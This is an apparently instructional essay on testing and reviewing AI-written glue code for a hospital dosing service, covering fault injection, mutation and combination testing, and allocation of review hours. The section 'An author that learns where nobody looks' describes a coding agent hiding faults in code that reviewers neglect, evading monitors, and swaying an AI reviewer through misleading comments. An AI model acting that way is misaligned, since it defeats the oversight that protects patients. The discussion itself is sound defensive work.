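Testers also use fault injection to estimate how a system would cope with an undiscovered bug inside a component. They often imitate the bug by changing a value at the interface, for example by flipping one bit or returning an error code. Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, checked how realistic these imitations are. They planted 2,957 faults, one at a time, in the source code of the C libraries Libxml2, Libbzip2 and SQLite. The faults were of kinds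 that often escape into released software, such as a missing check. The researchers then compared what the faulty and correct versions of each library wrote to memory that the calling program could read.

About 62% of the faults had no effect that the calling program could see. The effects of the others differed from the usual imitations in three ways:

- Faults that corrupted data usually corrupted a lot of it. The median was between 50 and 110 bytes, far more than a single bit or byte.
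- About three-quarters of the wrong return values came with corrupted data.
- Many failures came with a correct return value. In SQLite, only 22.5% of the crashes, hangs and wrong outputs involved a wrong one.

Glue code that checks only the return value would therefore miss most of these SQLite failures. A more realistic test for the hospital is a gateway reply that reports success but has the wrong order number and volume.

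The errors the study calls "actual" also came from planted faults, though such faults are known to imitate real bugs fairly well. The libraries share memory with the programs that call them, so the byte counts don't apply to components that exchange messages over a network. Lanzaro and colleagues add that realism matters less when testers only want to find inputs that break a program. The hospital can start by testing with late, lost and repeated replies.

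### Planting mistakes to check the tests

Interface mutation checks the tests instead of the program. A tool copies the glue code, puts one small mistake in a call, and runs all the tests. If they all pass, they would miss the same mistake in the real code. The tool then repeats this with other mistakes. In the hospital's glue code, it might remove the conversion from pounds, leave out the order number, swap the patient's number and the bed number, or replace the nurse's login with the service's own account.

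Suppose the tool plants 40 mistakes and at least one test fails for 31 of them. The other nine show where tests are missing, except for any that don't change what the program does, which a person has to pick out. Planting mistakes like this is worth doing once the hospital has a set of integration tests, particularly if an agent wrote them.

Tests can catch every planted mistake and still expect the wrong answers. If the glue code treats pounds as kilograms, a test may expect 308 milligrams for a patient who should get 140. Any planted mistake that changes the 308 makes this test fail, so the tool counts it as caught. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, point out that mutation testing starts with tests that all pass, which excludes any test that has exposed an existing bug.

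A study of over 100,000 Java tests written by 11 AI models found a similar problem with coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. When the models saw correct code, those whose tests covered more of it generally caught more bugs, but when the code already contained a bug, coverage was a poor guide to whether the tests would find it.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Some faults appear only when several conditions occur together. Suppose an order has ten conditions that can each be true or false, such as the gateway being slow or the patient being a child. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many to test with a real pump. Six tests are enough to cover every true/false combination of any two conditions.

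| Test | Conditions that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each condition is true in three of tests 2 to 6, and no two conditions have the same three. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five, which is why this works for ten conditions. Take any two of them:

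- Both are false in test 1.
- Each is true at least once while the other is false, because their sets of three are different.
- Both are true at least once, because two sets of three can't fit into five tests without overlapping.

Any three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, so the six tests must miss at least two of them. Suppose A means that the gateway is slow, B that the pharmacy supplies the drug in two concentrations, and C that the patient is a child. A and B are both true only in tests 2 and 3, and C is true in both. The tests would therefore miss a fault that affects only adults when the gateway is slow and the pharmacy supplies two concentrations.

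Software failures usually depend on only a few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that testing every pair of conditions could have detected 97% of the faults behind 109 medical-device recalls, and that the most complex fault involved four conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* describes later work on thousands of failure reports, in which all or nearly all failures involved at most six. NIST therefore recommends testing every combination of four to six conditions where strong assurance is needed. For the hospital's ten conditions, covering every group of four would take at least 16 tests, since any four conditions have 16 combinations.

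These figures are encouraging for a medical system, but combination testing helps only if the relevant condition is on the list. If nobody lists "the database stores pounds", testers won't deliberately include it in any combination. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their argument to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. The hospital's double dose needs its own test because it happens when the nurse enters the order again after the glue code has stopped waiting. Combination testing is better suited to independent choices, such as settings, software versions and types of patient.

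### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

The agent that writes the glue code often writes the tests too. If it mistakenly treats the database's weights as kilograms, the tests will repeat the error and pass.

In a real example from Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, a Java function was supposed to compare two pieces of text by their contents, but it returned "false" when the same text was stored in two different kinds of object. A model given the faulty function wrote a test requiring "false", but when given the corrected function, it wrote one requiring "true".

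In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write short programs, and kept some that gave wrong answers. They then asked the model that wrote each program to write tests for the same task. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the request continued the conversation containing the faulty code, and 25% when it was made in a fresh session with only the task description.

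Giving the model the description as well as the code barely helped, and neither did asking it to reason step by step or check its own tests. Both the 14% and the 25% came from tests that ran more than 95% of the code on average, and the fresh sessions' tests often triggered the faulty behaviour less. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the results the tests expect.

The models were fairly small, the tasks were short, and the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect. Ordinary detection rates are probably higher, but all five models did better in fresh sessions. Using a fresh session is an easy precaution, though it still left three-quarters of these faults undetected.

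A fresh session without access to the glue code can still misinterpret an ambiguous contract in the same way as the session that wrote the code. If the contract lists "weight" without a unit, both sessions may treat the value as kilograms, and so may a different model. Where a wrong value could hurt someone, a person who knows the facts should supply the expected result. The chief pharmacist can work out by hand that a 154-pound patient needs 140 milligrams, and the ward manager can specify which records a nurse may open. A model can turn these answers into test code without access to the glue code.

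The coding agent shouldn't be able to change the finished tests, and it shouldn't see all of them. Otherwise it could write code that handles only the cases in the tests. When a test fails, a person should decide whether the test or the code is wrong.

### Using AI to write integration tests

Xu and colleagues built IntTestGen, which uses a language model to write Java tests that run a project's real classes (the units that Java code is divided into) instead of mocks. IntTestGen first searches the project for examples of how existing code creates and calls each class. The model then writes tests, the system runs them, and the model repairs those that fail. On 14 open-source projects, the researchers compared IntTestGen with PANTA, which also uses a language model, and EvoSuite, an older search-based tool.

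| | IntTestGen | PANTA | EvoSuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines covered in the classes under test | 88.8% | 68.8% | 61.5% |
| Planted mistakes detected | 52.0% | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| Lines covered in other classes, per project | 1,197 | 819 | 699 |

On five newer projects, IntTestGen still covered more code than PANTA but detected almost the same share of planted mistakes, 47.1% compared with 46.9%. Avoiding mocks probably explains only part of its advantage on the older projects, because PANTA used mocks for just 7 of the 130 classes in those projects. IntTestGen also ran for an average of 17 rounds, compared with 7 for PANTA.

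The study doesn't report how many real bugs the tests find or how often they raise false alarms. IntTestGen keeps only tests that pass, so if a test fails because it exposes a bug in the code, the system will try to "repair" the test or discard it. Its tests are therefore better at catching later changes that break working code than at finding existing bugs. The hospital would have to change this step so that a person reviews each failing test.

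IntTestGen did worst on a project that reads curl commands. The project's code didn't include the rules for those commands, so the model often made up invalid commands, and its tests detected only 10% of the planted mistakes. The model would probably have the same trouble with the pump gateway's messages without the documentation.

### Using AI to audit the connections

Agents can also read both sides of a connection and look for faults directly. Momeu and Sen (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, tried this on bindings, Rust code that lets other Rust programs use a C or C++ library. Rust's compiler can't check the library's code, so the binding has to enforce the library's rules.

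A Rust binding for the SSH library libssh2 lets a program written entirely in safe Rust read deleted memory. One of the binding's functions returns text that libssh2 deletes the next time the program calls the function, but the binding lets the program keep using the old text. A reviewer who looked only at the Rust code could easily miss this, because the C library determines when the text is deleted.

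The agents examined 19 widely used Rust packages: 16 bindings and three packages that use bindings. They found 269 defects, including 213 that could cause undefined behaviour. The median audit cost $42. Momeu and Sen reported 78 of the defects to the packages' maintainers, who had fixed 24 and rejected none when the paper appeared. The other reports were still open, so the share that maintainers will accept isn't known.

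False alarms were rare in a separate experiment, in which two models carried out 24 audits of one package with different instructions. An AI judge rated only one of their 838 findings false, but many were repeats, and the findings covered just 86 different defects. The researchers also asked agents to find 25 new defects in a package that had few left. In each of six audits, the agents reported one or two and didn't invent more to reach the target.

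An AI judge, not a person, graded the 838 findings. A second AI judge checked a sample and mostly agreed with the first, except on findings about contracts that omitted a condition. The first judge rated 14 of 17 such findings trivial, while the second rated 14 of the same 17 real.

The audits also missed defects. Of the 51 that weren't already public, 15 turned up in only one of the 24 audits, so combining several cheap audits finds more than relying on one. The agents found no new defects in contracts when their instructions didn't mention contracts. The hospital should give an auditing agent its seam inventory and ask about each type of fault by name.

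The low rate of false alarms may not carry over to the hospital. An agent can confirm many suspected memory errors by running the program with tools called sanitizers, but no such tool can detect that 308 milligrams is the wrong dose.

### The hospital's test list

The approver can now turn the inventory into tests. The tests below use the invented drug at a dose of 2 milligrams per kilogram, in a solution of 10 milligrams per millilitre unless the table gives another strength. All patients are fictional, and the pump isn't attached to anyone.

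| Seam | Method | What the tester does | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database – calculator | Integration test | Enters a weight of 154 pounds on the ward's screen and orders the drug | The pump delivers 14 ml |
| Database – calculator | Integration test | Orders the drug for patients whose stored weight is −1, 0 or blank | The service refuses and asks for a weight |
| Database – calculator | Integration test | Gives a child an old weight equal to 12 kg and a new one equal to 20 kg | The pump delivers 4 ml, not 2.4 ml |
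| Calculator – gateway | Integration test | Repeats the first order with a solution of 5 mg per ml | The pump delivers 28 ml |
| Calculator – gateway | Contract test | Has the supplier send the agreed requests to each new version of the gateway | The replies match the examples |
| Calculator – gateway | Fault injection | Delays the confirmation for 10 seconds and sends the same form again | The pump delivers one dose |
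| Calculator – gateway | Fault injection | Disconnects the gateway | The service confirms no orders |
| Calculator – gateway | Fault injection | Returns "success" with the wrong order number and volume | The service warns staff and doesn't record the order as confirmed |
| Database – gateway | Fault injection | Makes the database refuse to save an order after the pump has started | The service warns staff and doesn't send the order again |
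| Database – gateway | Integration test | Moves the patient to another bed while the order form is open | The wards have to decide |
| Login – database | Integration test | Logs in as a nurse and requests a patient on another ward | The database refuses |
| Login – database | Integration test | Lets the login expire while the form is open, then sends the order | The service refuses |
| Login – gateway | Integration test | Logs in as a nurse and orders a drug that only a doctor may prescribe | The gateway's wrapper refuses |
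| All | Combination test | Places six orders that cover every pair of ten conditions | Each result matches what the owners worked out beforehand |
| All | Interface mutation | Removes each conversion and check from a copy of the glue code, one at a time | At least one test fails each time |

Disconnecting the gateway is one of the easiest tests on the list, and it would show whether the agent had written a stand-in that confirms every order. The test with the moved patient has no required result yet, because nobody has decided whether the service should find the pump at the new bed or refuse the order. The agent has probably already chosen one of these behaviors in the glue code without telling anyone.

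## Dividing review and testing time

The hospital still has to run the tests on its list, read the glue code and follow up anything suspicious. Suppose the approver has 40 hours to do this. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that the median respondent spent 6–10 hours a week on reviews. At that rate, 40 hours is four to seven weeks of one person's reviewing.

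It makes more sense to spend each hour of review or testing where it most reduces expected loss than to split the time evenly. An even split would spend as long on code that handles a log file as on code that handles patient permissions.

### The next hour

The expected loss from an item, *L*, is the chance that it contains a fault multiplied by the harm the fault would do. An item can be a seam, a type of fault or the inside of a vetted component. A 50% chance of a permissions fault that would do 100 units of harm gives an expected loss of 50. The unit is arbitrary, but it has to be the same for every item.

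Review usually has diminishing returns, because people find the easy faults first. A simple way to model this is to assume that every hour removes the same fraction of whatever is left. After *h* hours, the remaining loss is

*L* × e^(−*kh*)

where *k* measures how fast the work reduces the loss. With *k* = 0.1, the first hour removes about 9.5% of the loss, and half is gone after seven hours. *Integrating a Model of Analytical Quality Assurance into the V-Modell XT* (2016) uses the same kind of curve for the chance that a method of finding defects misses one.

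The approver wants the smallest total remaining loss for a fixed number of hours. At any moment, work on an item removes loss at a rate of *kL* × e^(−*kh*) per hour. If two items are both getting time and one has a higher rate, moving a little time to that item lowers the total. In the best plan, every item that gets time must therefore end at the same rate. Calling that rate λ and solving for the hours gives

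*h* = (1/*k*) × ln(*kL*/λ)

If *kL* is below λ, the item gets no time, because even its first hour would remove less than an hour spent elsewhere.

λ is the loss removed per hour at the point where time runs out. One extra hour would remove roughly that much more, so the approver can use λ to argue for a bigger budget. The approver can find λ by trying different values until the hours add up to the total. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses the same kind of optimisation to divide a fixed number of tests.

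### Five items and 40 hours

The following losses are invented, and *k* is 0.1 for every item.

| Item | Loss at the start | Hours | Loss left | Loss left after an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 50 | 18.1 | 8.2 | 22.5 |
| Units | 30 | 13.0 | 8.2 | 13.5 |
| Retries | 20 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Inside of the dose calculator | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Logging | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Total | 110 | 40 | 34.6 | 49.4 |

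Deciding one step at a time gives the same answer. The first 5.1 hours go to permissions, which reduces its loss from 50 to 30, the same as units. Permissions and units then get 4.1 hours each, which reduces the loss for both to 20, the same as retries. The last 26.8 hours are split equally among the three.

Here λ is 0.82, so a 41st hour would remove about 0.8 units of loss. The first hour on the calculator would remove only about 0.6. The calculator would get time only if the budget rose above 49 hours.

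Giving the calculator zero hours depends on trusting its proof. If its expected loss is 20, it should get 6.7 hours. Even a small chance that the proof doesn't apply to the installed version can be enough to justify some time. Suppose the loss is 20 if the proof doesn't apply and 6 if it does. Once the chance that it doesn't apply exceeds about 16%, the expected loss is above 8.2 and the calculator should get some time.

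Even moderate doubt about the vetting is therefore enough to change the plan. Settling the doubt often takes less time than reviewing the component. Running the proof checker and comparing version numbers might take an hour, and the result could free several hours or show that the calculator needs them.

### Estimating the loss

A piece of code's connections to other code can help predict whether it will fail. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Dependency Neighborhoods and Failures* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) describes earlier work on Windows Server 2003 that used dependencies to predict which program files would fail. About 73% of the flagged files did fail, and the method flagged about 75% of all the files that failed. In the Eclipse programming tool, 71% of the components that used compiler packages were prone to failure, compared with 14% of those that used user-interface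 packages.

It's harder to say which kinds of dependency make a component more likely to fail. Zimmermann and colleagues asked Microsoft developers what would raise a component's risk, then checked their answers against Windows Vista and three versions of Eclipse. Of the 110 developers who replied, 99 said that depending on a component with many past failures would raise the risk. This was mostly true in Eclipse, but Vista showed no detectable relationship. Depending on components with complicated code was associated with more failures in Eclipse and fewer in Vista.

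In the Vista study, most developers expected a well-tested neighbouring component to lower the risk of failure, but the researchers found no such effect. They suggest that failures may stay local instead of spreading between components. If so, the hospital would learn little about the code that calls the calculator by auditing the calculator carefully. The researchers also concluded that a complicated interface seemed to raise the risk more than complicated code behind it. These are correlations in one product, but they are a reason not to lower the risk estimate for connecting code merely because it touches a vetted component.

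Defects also cluster in ways an organisation can learn to predict from its own records. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores each code change by how likely it is to cause an incident. In the paper's example, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

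Meta can train such a model because it has a long record of changes and incidents. The hospital has no such record, and using another organisation's is risky. Basili and Shull (2005), in *Evolving Defect "Folklore"*, compared seven sets of defect data and found patterns within an organisation that didn't hold in other environments. Two of the sets even differed on whether interface defects took a lot of effort to fix. One finding that probably does apply elsewhere is that small modules were no less error-prone than large ones, so a 30-line wrapper shouldn't get a low estimate just because it is short.

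Reviewers used to read less closely when they knew that a colleague's code usually worked, but AI authorship also removes that clue. One of Newman's interviewees said that reviewers now need to scrutinize every change "as if an intern has written the code", because nobody knows how much the named author was involved.

The hospital will have to base its estimates mostly on its own seam inventory. For each row, the person who would deal with the consequences of a fault can rate the harm, and someone who has read a sample of the glue code can estimate how likely a fault is.

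### Estimating how fast people find faults

A rate such as "two defects an hour" is hard to reuse because it depends on how many defects are left to find. With *k* = 0.1, a reviewer who stays equally good at the job finds about 2.3 of 24 defects in the first hour and 0.3 in the twentieth.

The hospital can measure *k* by planting mistakes in a copy of the glue code. If a reviewer finds 8 of 20 in five hours, then *k* = ln(20/12)/5, or about 0.10. Twenty mistakes is a small sample, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.20. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than real ones.

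*k* can differ between items, and it affects the plan in an odd way. In the next table, only *k* for permissions changes.

| *k* for permissions | Hours for permissions | Loss left there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.05 | 20.2 | 18.2 |
| 0.02 | 15.8 | 36.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 47.6 |

Permissions need more time when review becomes somewhat slower, but if it becomes very slow, the hours are better spent elsewhere and most of the loss remains. When *k* is very low, the hospital needs a different method. Removing the glue account's right to read patient records would reduce the loss more than 18 hours of reading would. A test can also have a much higher *k* than reading. Entering a weight of 154 pounds and measuring what the pump delivers might take half an hour and expose the fault. The approver should run tests like that first, then estimate the remaining losses.

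Reviewers may also be slower than they used to be. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked to compare their reviews now with those before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they now more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, and 19% said less often. More than half felt more drained by reviews. The volume of code is one reason. At Meta, lines per change rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer by 51%. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that people exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over human-written code.

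Much AI-written code apparently gets no review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 changes that agents proposed to popular open-source projects, and 61% have no recorded review. Agents were the only reviewers for 59% of the rest. Maintainers may have read some changes without commenting, so the records don't show how many were merged unread. Still, the 40 hours should be booked in the reviewers' calendars rather than added to an already full week.

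### What an AI reviewer adds

An AI reviewer can read all 1,200 lines in minutes, but estimates of how many defects it will find vary widely. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review systems on 174 changes, each with a known defect. The best systems, which ran GPT-5.2 or GPT-5-mini and revised their first drafts, found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%.

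On average, AI judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, so a team that estimated its *k* from the usefulness of the comments would badly overestimate it. The rating is also unreliable, since the three judges scored the same comments at 58%, 78% and 98%.

Newer models do much better on a different test. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The agents weren't told that there was a bug, and they got credit only if they identified it in their first five comments. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, taking about ten minutes and costing $2.97 per change. An older Opus model found 47.7%.

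The formula can turn these results into hours of human review at *k* = 0.1.

| Reviewer | Known defects found | Hours for a person to remove the same share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with self-revision | 33.0% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% | 12.7 |

The rows come from different tests, and the share of defects found isn't the share of harm prevented. But the results vary enough that a hospital shouldn't choose a number for "AI review" without testing the system it plans to use.

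Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs and that humans and the best agent together catch 82.1%. The researchers took half of the bugs from comments that people made during review and half from bugs that reviewers had missed, so neither figure measures human skill. Nobody tested people and agents working together, and the 82.1% just adds the missed bugs that the agent caught to the half that people had caught.

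The agent missed about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. This counts against *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that human review of AI-written code provides "no genuine assurance" and that agents can serve every purpose of review. People were relatively better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, and agents at catching severe bugs. *The End of Code Review* is more convincing about scale, since human review capacity doesn't grow when agents write more code.

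A good AI reviewer may not change how people should divide their time. If it removes 70% of every loss, the losses stay in the same proportion, so each item should get the same hours as before. The plan changes only if the AI is better at some items than others. For example, if it removes 30% of the permissions loss and 70% of every other loss, permissions should get 23.7 of the 40 human hours instead of 18.1.

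Uneven performance like this is likely. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, agents' odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, project knowledge or a running program. Bugs were harder to find in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on two private company code collections, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. The agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and only 8% of their steps ran code.

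The connections between the hospital's software components have the features that made bugs hard to find. Nothing in the glue code shows that the database stores weights in pounds or that only doctors may order a certain drug. People should spend more of their review and testing time on questions like these, where the answer is found on a ward or in the pharmacy.

Someone also has to fix a defect after it is found before the loss goes down. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that programmers adopted only 16.6% of agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers' suggestions. That may explain why, in Newman's survey, developers who used AI for reviews found it no easier to keep up. They may also have started using it because they were already behind, so the survey shows only that AI review hasn't solved the problem, not that it is useless.

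### Working with made-up numbers

The inputs are guesses, but the plan isn't very sensitive to them because the hours depend on the logarithm of the loss. If the permissions loss is 100 instead of 50, permissions should get 22.7 hours. If it is 25, they should get 13.5. If the approver plans for 50 and the permissions loss is actually 100, the remaining loss is 42.8, compared with 41.0 if the approver had known the correct value.

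The exact shape of the curve matters little here too. If the remaining loss is *L*/(1 + *kh*), which falls more slowly than the exponential, the best allocation is 19.1, 12.5, 8.4, 0.1 and 0 hours, with every item within about an hour of the original plan.

Curves that start flat are a bigger problem. In an example from *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013), module 2 has 15 defects. The tester should start with module 1 if it has 24 defects, but with module 2 if module 1 has 25. The tester wants to maximise the chance that the software works when somebody uses it, and a module with 25 defects will probably fail even after one is fixed. If the approver keeps finding new faults in the first hours of reviewing the retry code, they should stop and have the agent rewrite it from a better contract.

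Misjudging an item that gets no time adds much more loss than being off by a factor of two elsewhere. If the calculator's loss is really 50, the original plan leaves 78.6 units of loss in total, while the best plan would leave 55.5. A seam that nobody listed causes the same problem, because it also gets no time.

The approver should therefore estimate each loss as a range and recalculate the plan at both ends. If permissions get between 13 and 23 hours under all the assumptions, the approver can start with 13 and decide on the rest later. If an item's allocation varies from zero to several hours, as the calculator's does, the approver should examine that item more closely before settling the plan.

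Minimum coverage protects against remaining errors in the estimates. Suppose the calculator and logging each get two hours at the start. If the original estimates were right, this raises the remaining loss from 34.6 to 36.3. If the calculator's loss is really 50 and the approver discovers this during those two hours, they can replan and finish with a remaining loss of 57.4 instead of 78.6. Most of the benefit comes from finding out early, so the minimum hours should come first.

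### Rare disasters and faults across several seams

A 1-in-1,000 chance of 20,000 units of harm has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 20 units. But a hospital may reasonably refuse to trade a small chance of killing a patient against a large chance of untidy logs. It can first set a limit on the risk of severe failures and spend the hours needed to meet it, then use expected loss to divide the remaining hours.

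Bringing a loss from *L* down to a ceiling *M* takes (1/*k*) × ln(*L*/*M*) hours. If the hospital wants the retry loss to be no more than 5, it needs 13.9 hours for retries instead of 8.9. The remaining 26.1 hours go to permissions and units, and the total loss left is 36.0. The ceiling raises the average loss by 1.4 units, a small increase worth accepting if retries could cause a fatal overdose. *Collective Risk Minimization* pairs the goal of minimizing risk for a fixed number of tests with the goal of using the fewest tests that keep the risk under a limit.

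The formula also adds up the items as if they were separate. But a reviewer could spend hours checking the gateway, the glue code and the order form one at a time without finding the double dose that a slow gateway can cause. Basili and Shull found that most fixes changed only one module, although people often had to examine others to understand the defect, so a reviewer could be looking at the right file without seeing the problem.

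The approver can also list whole user journeys as separate items. For example, "a nurse places an order and the confirmation is late" involves several connections between components, and the approver can assign it its own loss and its own review and testing hours. Those hours should go to one person who follows the order from login to pump, rather than to separate reviewers who each check one stage.

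Another approach, from *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022), starts with the smallest combinations of components whose joint failure would bring down the system. It divides the tests so that the combination with the fewest gets as many as possible. For example, a nurse might be able to order a forbidden drug only if both the service and the gateway's wrapper fail to check permissions. That pair needs enough tests in total, even if each check looks fairly safe. This rule is sensible for setting minimum coverage because a high average can't hide a combination that hardly anyone has tested.

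### An author that learns where nobody looks

A fixed review plan leaves places where mistakes are never caught. If developers train an agent on code that passed review, they reward clean code only where reviewers look. The agent's mistakes can then accumulate in the unreviewed parts without any intent on its part, and an agent that wanted to hide something would have even more reason to put it there. Even within one project, an agent that can read old review comments can work out, for example, that nobody has ever commented on the logging code.

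Meta's system, an example of how this could work at scale, has automatically approved and merged more than 331,000 low-risk changes. These caused incidents at about one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but the system had selected them because they looked safe, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good the automatic review is. Meta has some protection against drift. It requires an AI tool's standard task to have a 60-day record with no incidents and few reversals before the task can skip human review, and it limits how many of the task's changes can go in each day. However, the 60-day record would not include faults that nobody noticed.

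Targeting review and testing time is still better than spreading it evenly. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an experiment on detecting agents that secretly misbehave. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, detection improved by about 15% when monitors selected which cases people should see, compared with having people oversee everything. The experiment didn't involve ordinary code review, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

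Random spot checks can cover the places that a targeted plan leaves out. Suppose a reviewer checks a random 10% of the low-priority code and notices half of the faults there. Any one fault then has a 5% chance of discovery. But if an agent has left 20 such faults, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 60 faults it is about 95%. Spot checks are therefore useful for showing that an agent makes mistakes repeatedly, but they can't replace the minimum hours on dangerous items, because they would probably miss a single disastrous fault.

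The random choice of what to check has to happen after the agent has finished, and the agent shouldn't be able to predict it or read the review plan. When a check finds a fault, the reviewer should search the rest of the code for the same one.

Spot checks can also help the approver plan the next review, provided the faults found in each group are scaled up to account for the blocks not read. Suppose a reviewer reads all 20 high-priority blocks of code and finds four faults, then reads 10 of the 100 low-priority blocks and finds one. The best estimate for the low-priority blocks is 10 faults, more than in the high-priority ones, although the raw counts suggest the opposite. One fault is weak evidence, but it would justify reading another 10 low-priority blocks. Jarmak adds that the sample should deliberately include the kinds of case in which the monitor is likely to fail.

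A coding agent can also influence the reviewer directly. In one task that Yang and colleagues examined, every model approved a faulty condition because the code comment and the description of the change both stated the intended behavior, which the code didn't implement. A hospital that uses an AI reviewer could run it once on only the code and the frozen contracts, with the coding agent's comments and descriptions removed.

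### The hospital's 40 hours

With these protections, the approver's plan might look like this.

| Work | Hours | When |
|---|---|---|
| Inside of the dose calculator: run the proof checker, compare versions, try the limits of the contract | 2 | First |
| Logging | 2 | First |
| Permissions | 15 | After the first checks |
| Units | 10 | After the first checks |
| Retries, including a late confirmation followed from login to pump | 7 | After the first checks |
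| Random spot checks of the remaining glue code | 4 | After the agent has finished |

If the original estimates are right, the plan leaves 40.3 units of loss, not counting anything the spot checks find. The formula alone would leave 34.6. The extra 5.7 units of loss come from protecting against wrong estimates, and an approver with good records from similar projects could use less of this protection.

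The approver should recalculate the losses about halfway through. Suppose the pump delivers the right dose for weights entered in pounds and kilograms, and the reviewer finds that one well-tested function does every conversion. The loss for units might then be 5 instead of the 11 predicted in the plan, and the approver can move some of the remaining time to permissions. If the reviewer instead finds three separate conversions with two different factors, the hospital should put the conversion in the wrapper and have the agent delete its own conversions, which is probably better than reading more of the code.

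## Approving the assembled system and checking it after changes

The approver must now use the audit reports, frozen contracts, test results and reviewers' notes to decide whether the service may go live. Companies that build aircraft, cars and medical devices face a similar decision whenever they reuse a component. Their rules require someone to recheck the component's assumptions for each new product. The Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 partly because it reused Ariane 4 software that relied on assumptions about the older rocket's flight path.

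### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. The official inquiry found that the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*). The system's software was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

1. One function aligned the unit before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4 this allowed staff to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it "for commonality reasons".
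2. The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold a value above 32,767.
3. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large, and the conversion caused an error.
4. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier for the same reason.
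5. The main unit sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke apart.

The function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

The engineers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that each of the three was physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had checked that reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The source code didn't explain the decision, so an outside reviewer was unlikely to notice it.

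A full system test could have exposed the problem, but the testers replaced the unit with a simulation, partly because they considered the real unit fully qualified. The inquiry board accepted their technical reasons for using a simulation but thought it risky to rely on the unit's separate qualification or its record on Ariane 4. Years of successful flights had shown that the software worked at Ariane 4's velocities.

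### How regulated industries treat a reused component

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. Its guidelines devote a chapter to the "safety element out of context", a component that a supplier designs before anyone knows which car will use it. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that the supplier writes down assumptions about the finished car, such as its timing limits and its other safety mechanisms. The carmaker receives a safety manual with instructions for integrating, configuring, testing and validating the component, and has to show that the assumptions hold in the actual car.

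US aviation rules go into more detail. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which the FAA still lists as active, describes one acceptable way to reuse software in aircraft. For each objective in the aviation software standard, the supplier claims full, partial or no credit and lists its assumptions and the remaining work. The integrator has to confirm the assumptions, finish the work, and check timing and memory use on the aircraft's own computer. If an assumption doesn't hold, the integrator gets no credit for the related objective. The FAA can issue an acceptance letter for the component, but acceptance in one project doesn't count as approval in another.

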